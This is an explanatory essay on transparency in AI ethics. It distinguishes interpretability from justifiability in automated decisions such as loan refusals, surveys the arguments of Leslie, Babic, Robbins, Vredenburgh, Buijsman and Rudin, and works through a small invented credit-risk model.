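# Explaining AI decisions to non-experts: interpretability as a meaning of transparency in AI ethics

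## What transparency means in AI ethics

In AI ethics, transparency requires that people be able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and whether those decisions are justified. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a machine-learning model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past applications, gave the application a low score. The applicant may want to know how and why the model arrived at that score, that is, which facts about income, debts or address counted, and how much. They may also want to know whether the bank's decision was acceptable, given those facts and that way of deciding.

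An answer to one of these questions may not answer the other. The bank might show, correctly and in full, that a gap in employment explains the low score, and the applicant might still think it unfair to penalize someone for years spent caring for a parent. Or the bank might prove that it tested the model for discrimination and followed every rule, and the applicant would still not know why this application failed. Because "transparency" covers both demands, people who agree that a bank's system should be transparent can want different things from the bank.

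### Two meanings and three tasks

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) is a guide for people who run AI projects in the UK public sector. David Leslie wrote it for The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guide starts from the dictionary definition of "transparent", which can describe an object that one can see through or a process that is open to inspection and free of secrets. Leslie holds that AI ethics needs both senses.

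Transparency in AI ethics can mean being able to see through a system or the system being open to inspection. The first meaning is interpretability, the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did in a particular case, and so to understand the rationale for its output. People often call this opening the black box. The second is justifiability. A system is justifiable if those responsible for it can demonstrate that how they designed and used it, and the particular decision, are all ethically permissible, fair, and safe enough to deserve public trust.

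Leslie then separates the process of building and running a system from its product, the outcome in a given case, and arrives at three tasks. The team must justify the process, by showing that it attended to ethics, fairness and safety from the beginning of the project to the end. It must explain the outcome, in plain language that a non-specialist can follow. And it must justify the outcome, by showing that this decision about this person meets the same ethical standards. (Two meanings applied to two objects would give four tasks. Leslie has no separate task of explaining the process; an account of how the bank built its model comes in only as evidence that the bank built it properly.)

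Leslie makes explaining an outcome the starting point for justifying it. The team first establishes what counted towards the decision, then weighs that against its ethical criteria. For example, a bank must know that an applicant's address lowered the score before it can ask whether address was standing in for ethnicity.

For Leslie, plain language also means that the explanation should be "socially meaningful" and translate the model's variables into the everyday terms of the life that the decision affects. Instead of writing that "feature 14 contributed −0.8 to the log-odds", a bank could write "Your score was lower because you have had three addresses in two years". This gives the applicant roughly the same information in terms they can recognise and dispute.

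### How a model can be open and opaque at once

Explaining a score is hard even though the bank owns the model and its engineers can read every number in it. Leslie accounts for this difficulty by dividing human reasoning into four levels, each of which requires a different kind of answer.

The logical level concerns rules and whether a reasoner applies them validly. At this level, every machine-learning model is what Leslie calls a "mathematical glass box". Even a neural network with a hundred million parameters (numbers set during training) is a closed system of computable operations that turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules. Anyone with enough patience could redo the arithmetic.

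The semantic level concerns what the parts mean, or in other words what role each one plays in producing the output. Leslie illustrates it with the simplest of statistical models, a linear regression with one input:

y = a + bx + ε

In the model y = a + bx + ε, suppose y is a credit score and x is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds. Then a is the starting value, b is the number of points each extra £1,000 adds, and ε is the remaining error. If b is 2, someone who earns £5,000 more scores 10 points more, whatever income they started from. Leslie gives three reasons why nobody needs a further tool to explain this model. It is linear, so a change in income always has a proportional effect; it is monotonic, so more income never lowers the score; and it has few enough parts for a person to grasp the whole.

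More powerful models lack these properties, but they are often more accurate. Income may affect the score differently for tenants and homeowners, and that difference may depend on age and the size of the loan. When the effect of each input depends on the values of many others, an engineer can list every multiplication that led to the score and still be unable to tell the applicant what part income played. The model is then open at the logical level but opaque at the semantic level, which is the level the applicant is asking about.

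A simple form does not guarantee understanding either. Leslie imagines the same linear equation with ten thousand inputs. Each coefficient still has a clear meaning, but no one can hold that many in mind. Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends partly on who is interpreting.

The "socially meaningful" translation belongs to the social level, which concerns practices, norms and intentions. The moral level concerns right and wrong. Leslie regards the levels as cumulative, with a technical account supporting the social one, which in turn provides the basis for moral judgement. Of the two meanings of transparency, interpretability covers the logical, semantic and social levels, and justifiability covers the moral level.

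Leslie wants an explanation to present the factors behind an output as evidence for it, as though a reasoning person had produced the result, and denies that these factors are "causes". This has some merit, since a loan applicant can challenge a reason. But a model may base a score on a correlation that no loan officer would offer as a reason, and presenting it as one misdescribes the system. It seems safer to establish what drove the output before asking whether it was a good reason.

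There are two broad ways to reach the semantic level. One is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. The other is a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the fact, usually for a model too complex to follow. Explanations also differ in scope, from a *local explanation* of a single output, such as one applicant's score, to a *global explanation* of how the model behaves across all cases. Leslie advises teams to think "local-first". This fits the refused applicant, but a journalist who wants to know how the bank treats part-time workers in general would need something closer to a global explanation.

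### What became of the guide

The 2019 text was the UK government's official public-sector guidance on AI ethics and safety. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, recount that the 2021 National AI Strategy recommended updating and expanding it, and that the Alan Turing Institute spent the next two years turning it into eight workbooks for civil servants. The workbooks no longer list transparency as a principle. Leslie's original four principles were fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, and the workbooks' six are sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. They describe explainability as the ability to explain *and justify* both processes and outcomes, so it keeps both meanings of transparency, although the name suggests only one. The series is now a set of online modules, and The Alan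 Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* lists the relevant one as "AI Explainability in Practice", with examples from social care.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a later teaching text, keeps the 2019 definition of both meanings almost unchanged but revises the test for justifiability. A team must now show that its process and its decision are sustainable, safe, fair and "driven by responsibly managed data".

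The Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, produced a parallel document, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. A 2017 independent review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended that the two bodies develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave them the job in 2018 (ICO, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*). They published the guidance in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*). It has separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code.

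The joint guidance uses "explanation" broadly. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations of how a system is governed from outcome-based explanations of what happened in a particular decision. It also names six types, which the Institute's teaching text lists as rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale explanation answers the applicant's "why?". A data explanation helps by showing the applicant which facts the system used. A fairness explanation mostly shows that the organisation took care to avoid bias, and most of it would count as justification in Leslie's 2019 scheme. Someone following this guidance could produce several documents with "explanation" in their titles without telling the applicant why the score was low.

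The guidance is still online, but the ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reported in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) that the ICO had published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

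### Rival uses of the same words

Leslie's vocabulary is one of several, and a reader who moves between documents will find the same words doing different work.

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, adds "explicability" to four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Explicability combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). Leslie instead pairs intelligibility with justifiability, which is different from accountability. An applicant who is told which manager is responsible knows whom to complain to, but not whether the refusal was acceptable. Leslie also uses "explicability" differently, to mean intelligibility alone.

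The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made a more basic criticism in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He argued that researchers were claiming their models were interpretable without saying what that meant, and that they wanted interpretability for purposes as different as trust, the discovery of causes, and fairness. Lipton divided interpretability into transparency of the model itself and post hoc explanation, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model might be transparent because a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because people understand the procedure that trained it. A model can be transparent in one of these ways but not another, and a huge linear model may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. Leslie more or less concedes this with the example of ten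 thousand inputs. Lipton also treats transparency as one route to interpretability, whereas Leslie treats interpretability as one part of transparency.

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency covers "what happened" in a system, explainability covers "how" it made a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the output means to the user. NIST does not include justification in this set, and it says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. NIST (2021) had used these terms differently in a draft taxonomy of October 2021, tying transparency to whether an output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability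 to whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the whole framework for public comment.

These are conventions, and there is little point in asking which is correct. Leslie's has a practical advantage for anyone who has to answer the refused applicant, because it follows the two things that the applicant may want to know. The usage from here on is therefore close to Leslie's:

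- *Transparency* is the whole ethical demand, with a note each time of which meaning is in play.
- *Interpretability* is the ability to know how and why a system behaved as it did in a particular case. It takes in both NIST's "how" and NIST's "why".
- An *explanation* is an account that someone gives to someone else of how and why a system reached its output. A bank's engineers may understand a score perfectly well while the applicant has received no explanation of it.
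- A *justification* consists of reasons for thinking that a decision, or the design of the system, is acceptable.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A non-expert here is anyone without training in machine learning. This group includes many highly educated people, and its members want explanations for different purposes.

The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about, here the loan applicant. Leslie says this person is likely to want a fair and reasonable decision that makes sense, and a way to find out what could be changed to get a different result. Most decision subjects have low to average technical knowledge and no special knowledge of lending. Some have an advocate, such as a lawyer or a care worker, who knows the field well but the technology only moderately. Leslie advises teams to plan explanations around the most disadvantaged people first, arguing that only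 this sets an acceptable baseline for everyone else.

*Operators* are the people who use a system's output in their own work, such as a loan officer who sees the score before deciding. (Leslie calls them implementers, and uses "system operator" for the technician who maintains the software.) They usually know their field well, and need an explanation to judge when to rely on the output and when to depart from it. Leslie observes that some experienced staff distrust automated advice while others defer to it too readily. Leslie and colleagues add that workers who fear blame for overruling the system may follow it against their own judgement. Operators also often have to explain the decision to the applicant, and can pass on only what they have understood.

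Members of the *general public*, as voters, taxpayers and possible future applicants, have to settle whether a bank or a government department should use such a system at all, and on what terms, rather than contest a particular decision. A local explanation of a stranger's score is of little use for this. They need a global account of how the system behaves and the justification for using it. One reason for wanting explanations, according to the Royal Society's *AI and interpretability policy briefing*, is that society has expectations about how much agency individuals have when others make decisions about them. The Alan Turing Institute recommends giving the public-facing part of an explanation early, because an account of a system's likely effects on individuals and society is often most useful before the system has helped to make any decisions.

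Organisations' purposes in explaining AI decisions do not always match the public's. *Can AI Explain Itself? (2020)*, a law firm's summary of a NIST draft, lists five purposes for explanations, including benefiting the user, benefiting the system's owner, and "societal acceptance", which means generating trust, particularly after an unwelcome outcome. A false explanation can generate trust as well as a true one can, so the public may be reassured without learning anything accurate about the system.

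## Deciding whether the person needs an explanation, a justification or both

When a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks "Why?", the bank can answer with an explanation, a justification or both, and the question rarely makes clear which the applicant wants. The choice is easy to overlook because people often want an explanation to help them judge whether the decision is justified. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI has this aim. But a full explanation may leave a decision looking unfair, as with the gap in employment, and a decision can be right even if the system reached it on grounds that nobody would defend.

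### How the two come apart

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple, fully open algorithm that orders the queue for donated organs. It weighs accepted factors sensibly, except that it cuts the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. The hospital could truthfully tell such a patient exactly why they had moved down the queue, but the decision would still be arbitrary. Learning the rule would, if anything, destroy the patient's trust in the system.

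*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a chess player makes a move because it leaves the board looking nicely balanced. If the move happens to be the best one available, it is justified, even though the player's reason for it has nothing to do with winning. Robbins's more serious example is an algorithm that correctly flags someone as a dangerous criminal, but does so because of their race, which is an unacceptable reason.

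Something similar could easily happen at the bank. Suppose its model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, and the applicant also has debts that would have led any careful lender to refuse. A loan officer who gives the debts as the reason has offered a sound justification but a false explanation. The difference matters even though this applicant would have been refused anyway, because the next applicant from that postcode may have no debts. Robbins notes that nobody should take the chess player's advice about a future move, and for the same reason nobody should rely on a model that was right by luck to make future decisions.

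Sometimes a person disputes the use of a model rather than its output. Researchers at Stanford built a model that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. Babic and colleagues point out that a patient might reasonably object to receiving such a prediction, and that explaining how the model arrived at it would not address the objection. The hospital would have to justify using the model in this way.

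### What each kind of reason does

Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act. A *normative reason* is a consideration that actually counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His reason explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

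A model has no motives, so an explanation should report the nearest thing to a motivating reason, which is whatever in the input and the learned parameters caused the output. A justification should give normative reasons, which come from outside the model: facts about the applicant, the purpose of lending, the law, and what people owe one another.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, make a similar distinction but pay more attention to the person affected. In their account, an explanation reports what happened and aims at understanding, while a justification offers reasons that the person could find reasonable even if they dislike the result. In their example of a refused loan, the explanation is that the applicant's income is below the threshold required to cover the monthly instalments safely. The justification is that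 the bank's credit policy protects applicants from risks they cannot bear, that it sets the threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people close to the threshold can get a different product or a second review.

Even these example answers don't fully separate explanation from justification. The word "safely" in the explanation already helps to justify the bank's decision. Real refusal letters mix the two much more, so someone checking a letter will often have to go through it sentence by sentence.

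Under these definitions, a justification, unlike an explanation, may appeal to a standard that played no part in the system's design, so long as the decision meets it. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside one wealthy neighbourhood. The company says that it hires locally to support the local economy, but this may conceal a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. A candidate who receives only the justification has no way of finding out whether it does.

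Their account is also inconsistent about what makes a justification succeed. In places the test is whether a reasonable person could accept the reasons, and elsewhere, following the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, it is whether the reasons actually persuade the recipient. These tests can give opposite results. An applicant may be satisfied by a smooth but misleading letter, or may be too angry to be persuaded by an honest one. It seems better to judge a justification by whether the person could reasonably accept it if they knew the facts.

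### Why a factor counts

An applicant who learns that a short credit history lowered their score might ask, "Why should that matter?" This question falls between a request for an explanation and a request for a justification. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that a description of the model's rules cannot answer it.

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two properties of machine-learning models that people tend to confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if nobody can give a sensible description of its rules, and *nonintuitive* if the rules make no apparent sense even when someone describes them. A better description helps only with inscrutability. People don't usually notice this limit because they can work out for themselves why a familiar rule makes sense. When a bank says that it counted missed payments against an applicant, for example, they can infer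 that the applicant is more likely to miss payments again. But firms often value machine learning precisely because it finds patterns that defy intuition. If the bank said that it had counted the hour at which the applicant filled in the form, nobody could infer the reason, and it would be hard to tell whether the rule was outrageous or merely surprising. Selbst and Barocas conclude that finding out why the rules are what they are requires asking about the process that produced the model.

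Even a rule that looks sensible may need to be justified as well as explained. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) considers a mortgage refused for lack of a long-term loan history. Loan history may count because it is a good sign of how responsibly someone handles credit, or only because it goes along with being well off, in which case using it may entrench existing inequality. The explanation "your loan history made the difference" is true either way.

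So "Why does that count?" calls for some explanation and some justification. The explanation covers the history of how the factor came to be in the model, what data the bank used and what it had the model predict. The justification addresses whether these are good enough grounds for refusing someone a mortgage.

### Whether justification is the better goal

If explanations and justifications are different, an organisation might decide to provide only justifications. Babic and colleagues come close to recommending this. They hold that what matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

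They argue that an effective explanation has to identify what drove the output. The usual post hoc methods build a simpler stand-in for a complex model and identify what drives the stand-in, which may differ from what drives the model. When people later discover that such an explanation was unfaithful, they trust the system less than before. A justification only has to give normative reasons, which people can supply by ordinary moral reasoning without knowing what went on inside the model. They also argue that trust doesn't depend on understanding. People have taken paracetamol for decades because they trust the trials and regulators behind it, even though researchers still don't fully know how it works.

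Much of this is persuasive. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue of 100 patients, in which 50 older White patients in poor health hold the top 50 places and 50 younger Black patients in good health hold the rest. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Nobody needs to know anything about the algorithm to see that the hospital has a great deal to justify, and an account of how each factor contributed to Tom's position would be a strange thing to offer him instead. (Babic and colleagues allow that someone might defend even this queue if it had come from a series of fair coin flips, though they think that chance is ordinarily the wrong way to allocate organs.)

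Two of their other examples suggest that the hospital still needs explanation. We know to object to the sports-car rule because we can read it. If the algorithm had been opaque, a hospital that checked its results by age, race and severity of illness might well have found nothing wrong, because nobody would have thought to check the colour of people's cars. In the other example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then notices that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. Whether this undermines the policy depends, they say, on *why* it happens. The White patients may really be sicker, or the hospital may be failing to detect sickness in Black patients. Finding out which takes explanatory work. This might not require opening up the model (a study of missed diagnoses could be enough), but it does require knowing how the system goes wrong.

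They also object more to the available methods than to explanation itself. They still favour interpretable models for critical decisions, but they say such models are hard to build for images, text and other complex data. Their argument gives a bank no reason to withhold a faithful explanation if one is available.

A defender of justification could reply that the loan officer, not the model, makes the decision. If officers give reasons, and the bank regularly checks that they apply the same reasons to everyone, unfair treatment will come to light whatever the software is doing. This would work where officers really decide on the reasons they give, but not where an officer looks at the score, agrees with it and then searches the file for an acceptable reason to write down.

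### Whether testing and good results are enough

A more radical suggestion is that many decisions need neither an explanation of how the system works nor a case-by-case justification, provided the system has proved reliable. Jongepier and Keymolen write in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have given far more attention to what explanations are and how to build them than to whether anyone should have a right to one.

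Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a machine or a person made it. A parent asks a child to explain hitting a sibling, but not to explain a sudden dance. This is a fairly moderate view, though people sometimes read Robbins as an opponent of explanation. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. It would be a pity to ban it because it is opaque. Likewise, when a bank's software flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment, and nobody much cares how the software picked it out.

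Robbins thinks that a refused loan, by contrast, does require an explanation, and concludes that opaque machine learning should not make the decision. He supports this with what he calls a catch-22: an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Babic and colleagues weaken this argument by pointing out that we might agree that a law school should consider only college grades and an admission test, and still need a model to determine how much weight to give each.

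Robbins also thinks that the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system. Most loan applicants who were told that their debt-to-income ratio was too high could not judge whether it was high enough to warrant a refusal, but a loan officer could. Robbins is right if the purpose of the explanation is to keep the system under human control. But applicants may need an explanation to contest a mistake or find out what to change, as Robbins concedes in a note.

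Other writers also apply the argument from reliability to high-stakes decisions. Buijsman (2026) describes and disputes their position in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust an opaque system's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the system is reliable, which requires sound design and expert scrutiny as well as good test scores. London argues that, where medicine lacks a theory of the underlying causes anyway, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed.

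Taylor arrives at a focus on outcomes by another route. To explain a decision, on Taylor's account, is to identify a factor that made a difference to it, in enough detail to serve the purpose of the person asking. This runs into three obstacles:

- Nobody may be able to recover the factors that made a difference from a very complex system.
- Some purposes call for the decider's reasons, and asking software for its reasons may be as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained.
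- Taking the demand seriously would mean scrutinising banks, insurers and government departments far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers.

Taylor therefore suggests judging automated systems by what they do. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever is going on inside it. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes matter, but think a *general* right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

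Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the purposes people wanted explanations for, such as protecting their autonomy. This concession matters a lot for the refused applicant. A regulator can learn a lot from refusal rates, but an applicant who hears that the bank refuses all groups at similar rates, and that its model is 90% accurate, still does not know whether they are among the 10% it gets wrong, or what to do next.

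### What people need in order to plan and to object

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the most developed case for such a right, starting from what people cannot do without an explanation. It describes how the school system in Washington, D.C., introduced a model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers the city had dismissed could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

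Vredenburgh's answer rests on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, a group of abilities that lets people have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them to pursue their own goals, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The abilities support one another, as it makes little sense to spend two years building up a credit record if a mistake could undo it and never be corrected. In Vredenburgh's view, an interest grounds a right only if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden on everyone else is tolerable. The interest in self-advocacy is weighty where institutions are hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid them. These institutions include courts, welfare offices and private bodies that control important goods, plausibly including mortgage lenders, but not services that recommend films.

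Vredenburgh defends a right to both a causal explanation and a "normative explanation", which is Vredenburgh's term for a justification, an account of the reasons that count in favour of a decision. The causal explanation covers the rules and how the system treats the population as a whole, and free experts would help people understand it. This would help an applicant plan, but it might not reveal that the bank had confused them with someone else of the same name. To find that out, they would need to see the data and reasoning in their own case.

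Buijsman argues that explanation matters even if we care only about outcomes, because an accurate model doesn't guarantee that people who use it will make accurate decisions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with a bonus for each correct answer, and could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with the system's help, since they stuck to their first answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

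Telling people how accurate a system is is also not enough. Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second 75%, a small difference given the 35-point gap in stated accuracy.

These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations help. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments the standard kinds of explanation have improved people's performance little or not at all, although a few studies had more success with explanations that made the system's answer easier to check. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

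The argument from contesting decisions seems stronger. An applicant who sees the data can correct factual errors. But an applicant may agree with every fact in the file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion, and that conclusion is difficult to dispute if the bank hasn't disclosed its reasoning.

Buijsman suggests designing the process so that the *decision* has an explanation even if the AI system doesn't. One health insurer lets its software pay out claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without any help from the software. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee who rejected it to explain why. A bank could do the same, approving the clearest applications automatically and leaving every refusal to a loan officer who has not seen the score. This is probably the most practical idea in the dispute. It has a small weakness, because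 the officer knows that the software did not approve the application and may be more inclined to refuse it.

### Whether people do any better

People do not explain their own decisions faithfully either. A loan officer who sincerely cites the applicant's debts as the reason for a decision may have been reacting to an accent. If nobody ever demanded to know what really caused the officer's decision, it can seem unreasonable to demand this of a machine. London makes much the same point about doctors.

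Babic and colleagues add an example from American law. An appeal judge who reviews a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors. The appeal judge does not ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was really just inclined to believe the police. Courts get by on justification, with the true causes of a ruling often hidden even from the judge who made it. (There are limits. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant.)

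Buijsman replies that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to assess, and that we would hardly bother to explain ourselves if it did not improve our decisions. A judge who gives a written reason is also under pressure to follow it in the next case, and can stop using it if an appeal court rejects it. But if the bank's staff write a plausible reason to go with a score, the model will keep scoring as before.

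Vredenburgh avoids the charge of double standards by applying the right to explanation to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. This seems the right approach. Suppose we hold the bank's model only to the standard we set for a decent loan officer, who gives reasons, lets people challenge them, and then sticks to them. The bank can promise to stick to its reasons only if they are the ones the model actually uses, or if a person makes the decision. So even this standard requires either a faithful explanation or a human decider, which defenders of pure justification may not like.

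### What people say they want

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, that spent five days considering whether they would give up accuracy for explanations. The jurors voted between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in two scenarios outside healthcare. Those who favoured explainability said it could help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument, and could help humans spot bias.

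*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Non-experts valued interpretability across a wide range of AI uses, and thought it more important when the stakes were high and resources scarce. In those same conditions, though, they put accuracy first if they had to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

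These findings give a bank no clear guidance. The juries suggest that people care more about explanations for a decision like a loan than for a diagnosis, while the seven studies suggest that people would give up explanations when a lot is at stake. Both made people choose between accuracy and explanation, but according to Buijsman, studies looking for a general trade-off between the two have not found a clear one. People were also judging imagined systems, and someone whom a bank has just refused a loan may feel differently.

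There is less evidence about justification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, states that doctors and patients often want to know that a model is well tested and reliable, rather than how it works. It gives no data for this. Tajouri and colleagues report that applicants rejected by universities in France usually ask for both an explanation and a justification.

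### Working out what is owed from the question

A person who asks "Why?" may want to know whether the decision was fair to them, or what they should change before they try again. These two questions, both taken from *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), need different answers. In most cases, the following steps should help determine whether the person needs an explanation, a justification or both.

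1. Consider what is at stake. If the decision is trivial or the person can reverse it at once, as with a blocked card payment, a short notice and a way to put things right will usually do. If it affects their home, income, health or liberty, go on.

2. Find out what the person wants to do with the answer. If they simply ask "Why?", ask them whether they want to know what counted, check for a mistake, try again or object. If there is no opportunity to ask, assume that they want both an explanation and a justification.

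3. If the answer depends on how the system behaved, they need an explanation. "What counted against me?", "Did you use my old address?" and "What should I change?" are all of this kind. A good justification is no substitute, and if nobody knows how the system behaved, the organisation should admit it.

4. If the person knows what counted and disputes whether it *should* have counted, they need a justification. So does someone who asks whether the organisation ought to be using such a system at all. Repeating the explanation more slowly will not help.

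5. If they ask "Was this fair?" or "Why does that matter?", they need both. Begin with the explanation, since the justification depends on it. A question about fairness may also require a comparison with how the system treated other people.

6. Check each sentence of the draft answer by imagining that the model had reached the same result in some other way. "Your three recent addresses lowered your score" might then be false, so it belongs to the explanation, and someone must verify it against the system. "The repayments would take more than half your income" would still be true and still be a reason to refuse, so it belongs to the justification. It becomes misleading if the letter presents it as what drove the score and nobody has checked that it did.

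## Finding out how the system reached its decision

Before anyone can tell the applicant why the score was low, someone at the bank has to find out. The methods for finding out are easier to follow with a small invented model, because we know the right answer in advance and can check each method's answer against it.

The model has two inputs. D is 1 if the applicant has recently defaulted on a debt and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise. From these it estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay:

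Risk = 0.10 + 0.30D + 0.20L + 0.25DL

The last term multiplies D by L, so it adds 0.25 only for people with both a recent default and a low income. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50. There are four possible cases, and our applicant is in the last row.

| Recent default (D) | Low income (L) | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | Approve |
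| Yes | No | 0.40 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.85 | Refuse |

An engineer can explain this refusal by reading the formula. A real credit model may have dozens of inputs and thousands of terms like DL, too many for anyone to explain a refusal this way. The bank must then either replace the model with an interpretable one or keep it and use a post hoc method to work out what drove each score.

### The case for a model that people can read

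In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for replacing the model. She argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If the usual simple stand-in imitated the complex model perfectly, the bank could use the stand-in to make the decisions and would not need the complex model. So the stand-in must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong for one applicant in ten, applicants have little reason to trust it.

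The bank could partly answer this by running both models on the applicant's file to see whether they agree. But Rudin also points out a more serious problem, that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS had used age and past offences instead. The explanation "You were rated high-risk because you are black" would then be false, even though it predicted the scores fairly well.

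An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too sweeping. "Without the default, the risk would have been 0.30" is exactly true of our loan model, even though nobody could use that sentence to score other applicants.

Rudin's other arguments are more practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence. Judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month can adjust the score sensibly only if they know how income affected it.

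Rudin thinks opaque models survive partly because they make money. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. A company couldn't charge much for such a simple model. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the owner published it. In cases like this, a company could end the opacity by publishing its model, without any explanation method.

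The other reason is a belief that readable models are less accurate. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers thought no model could be both readable and accurate. Seven very different kinds of model predicted default with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. The most accurate was a readable model that adds up points in two layers. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with only seven end points, which took about eight seconds to compute, reached about 72%.

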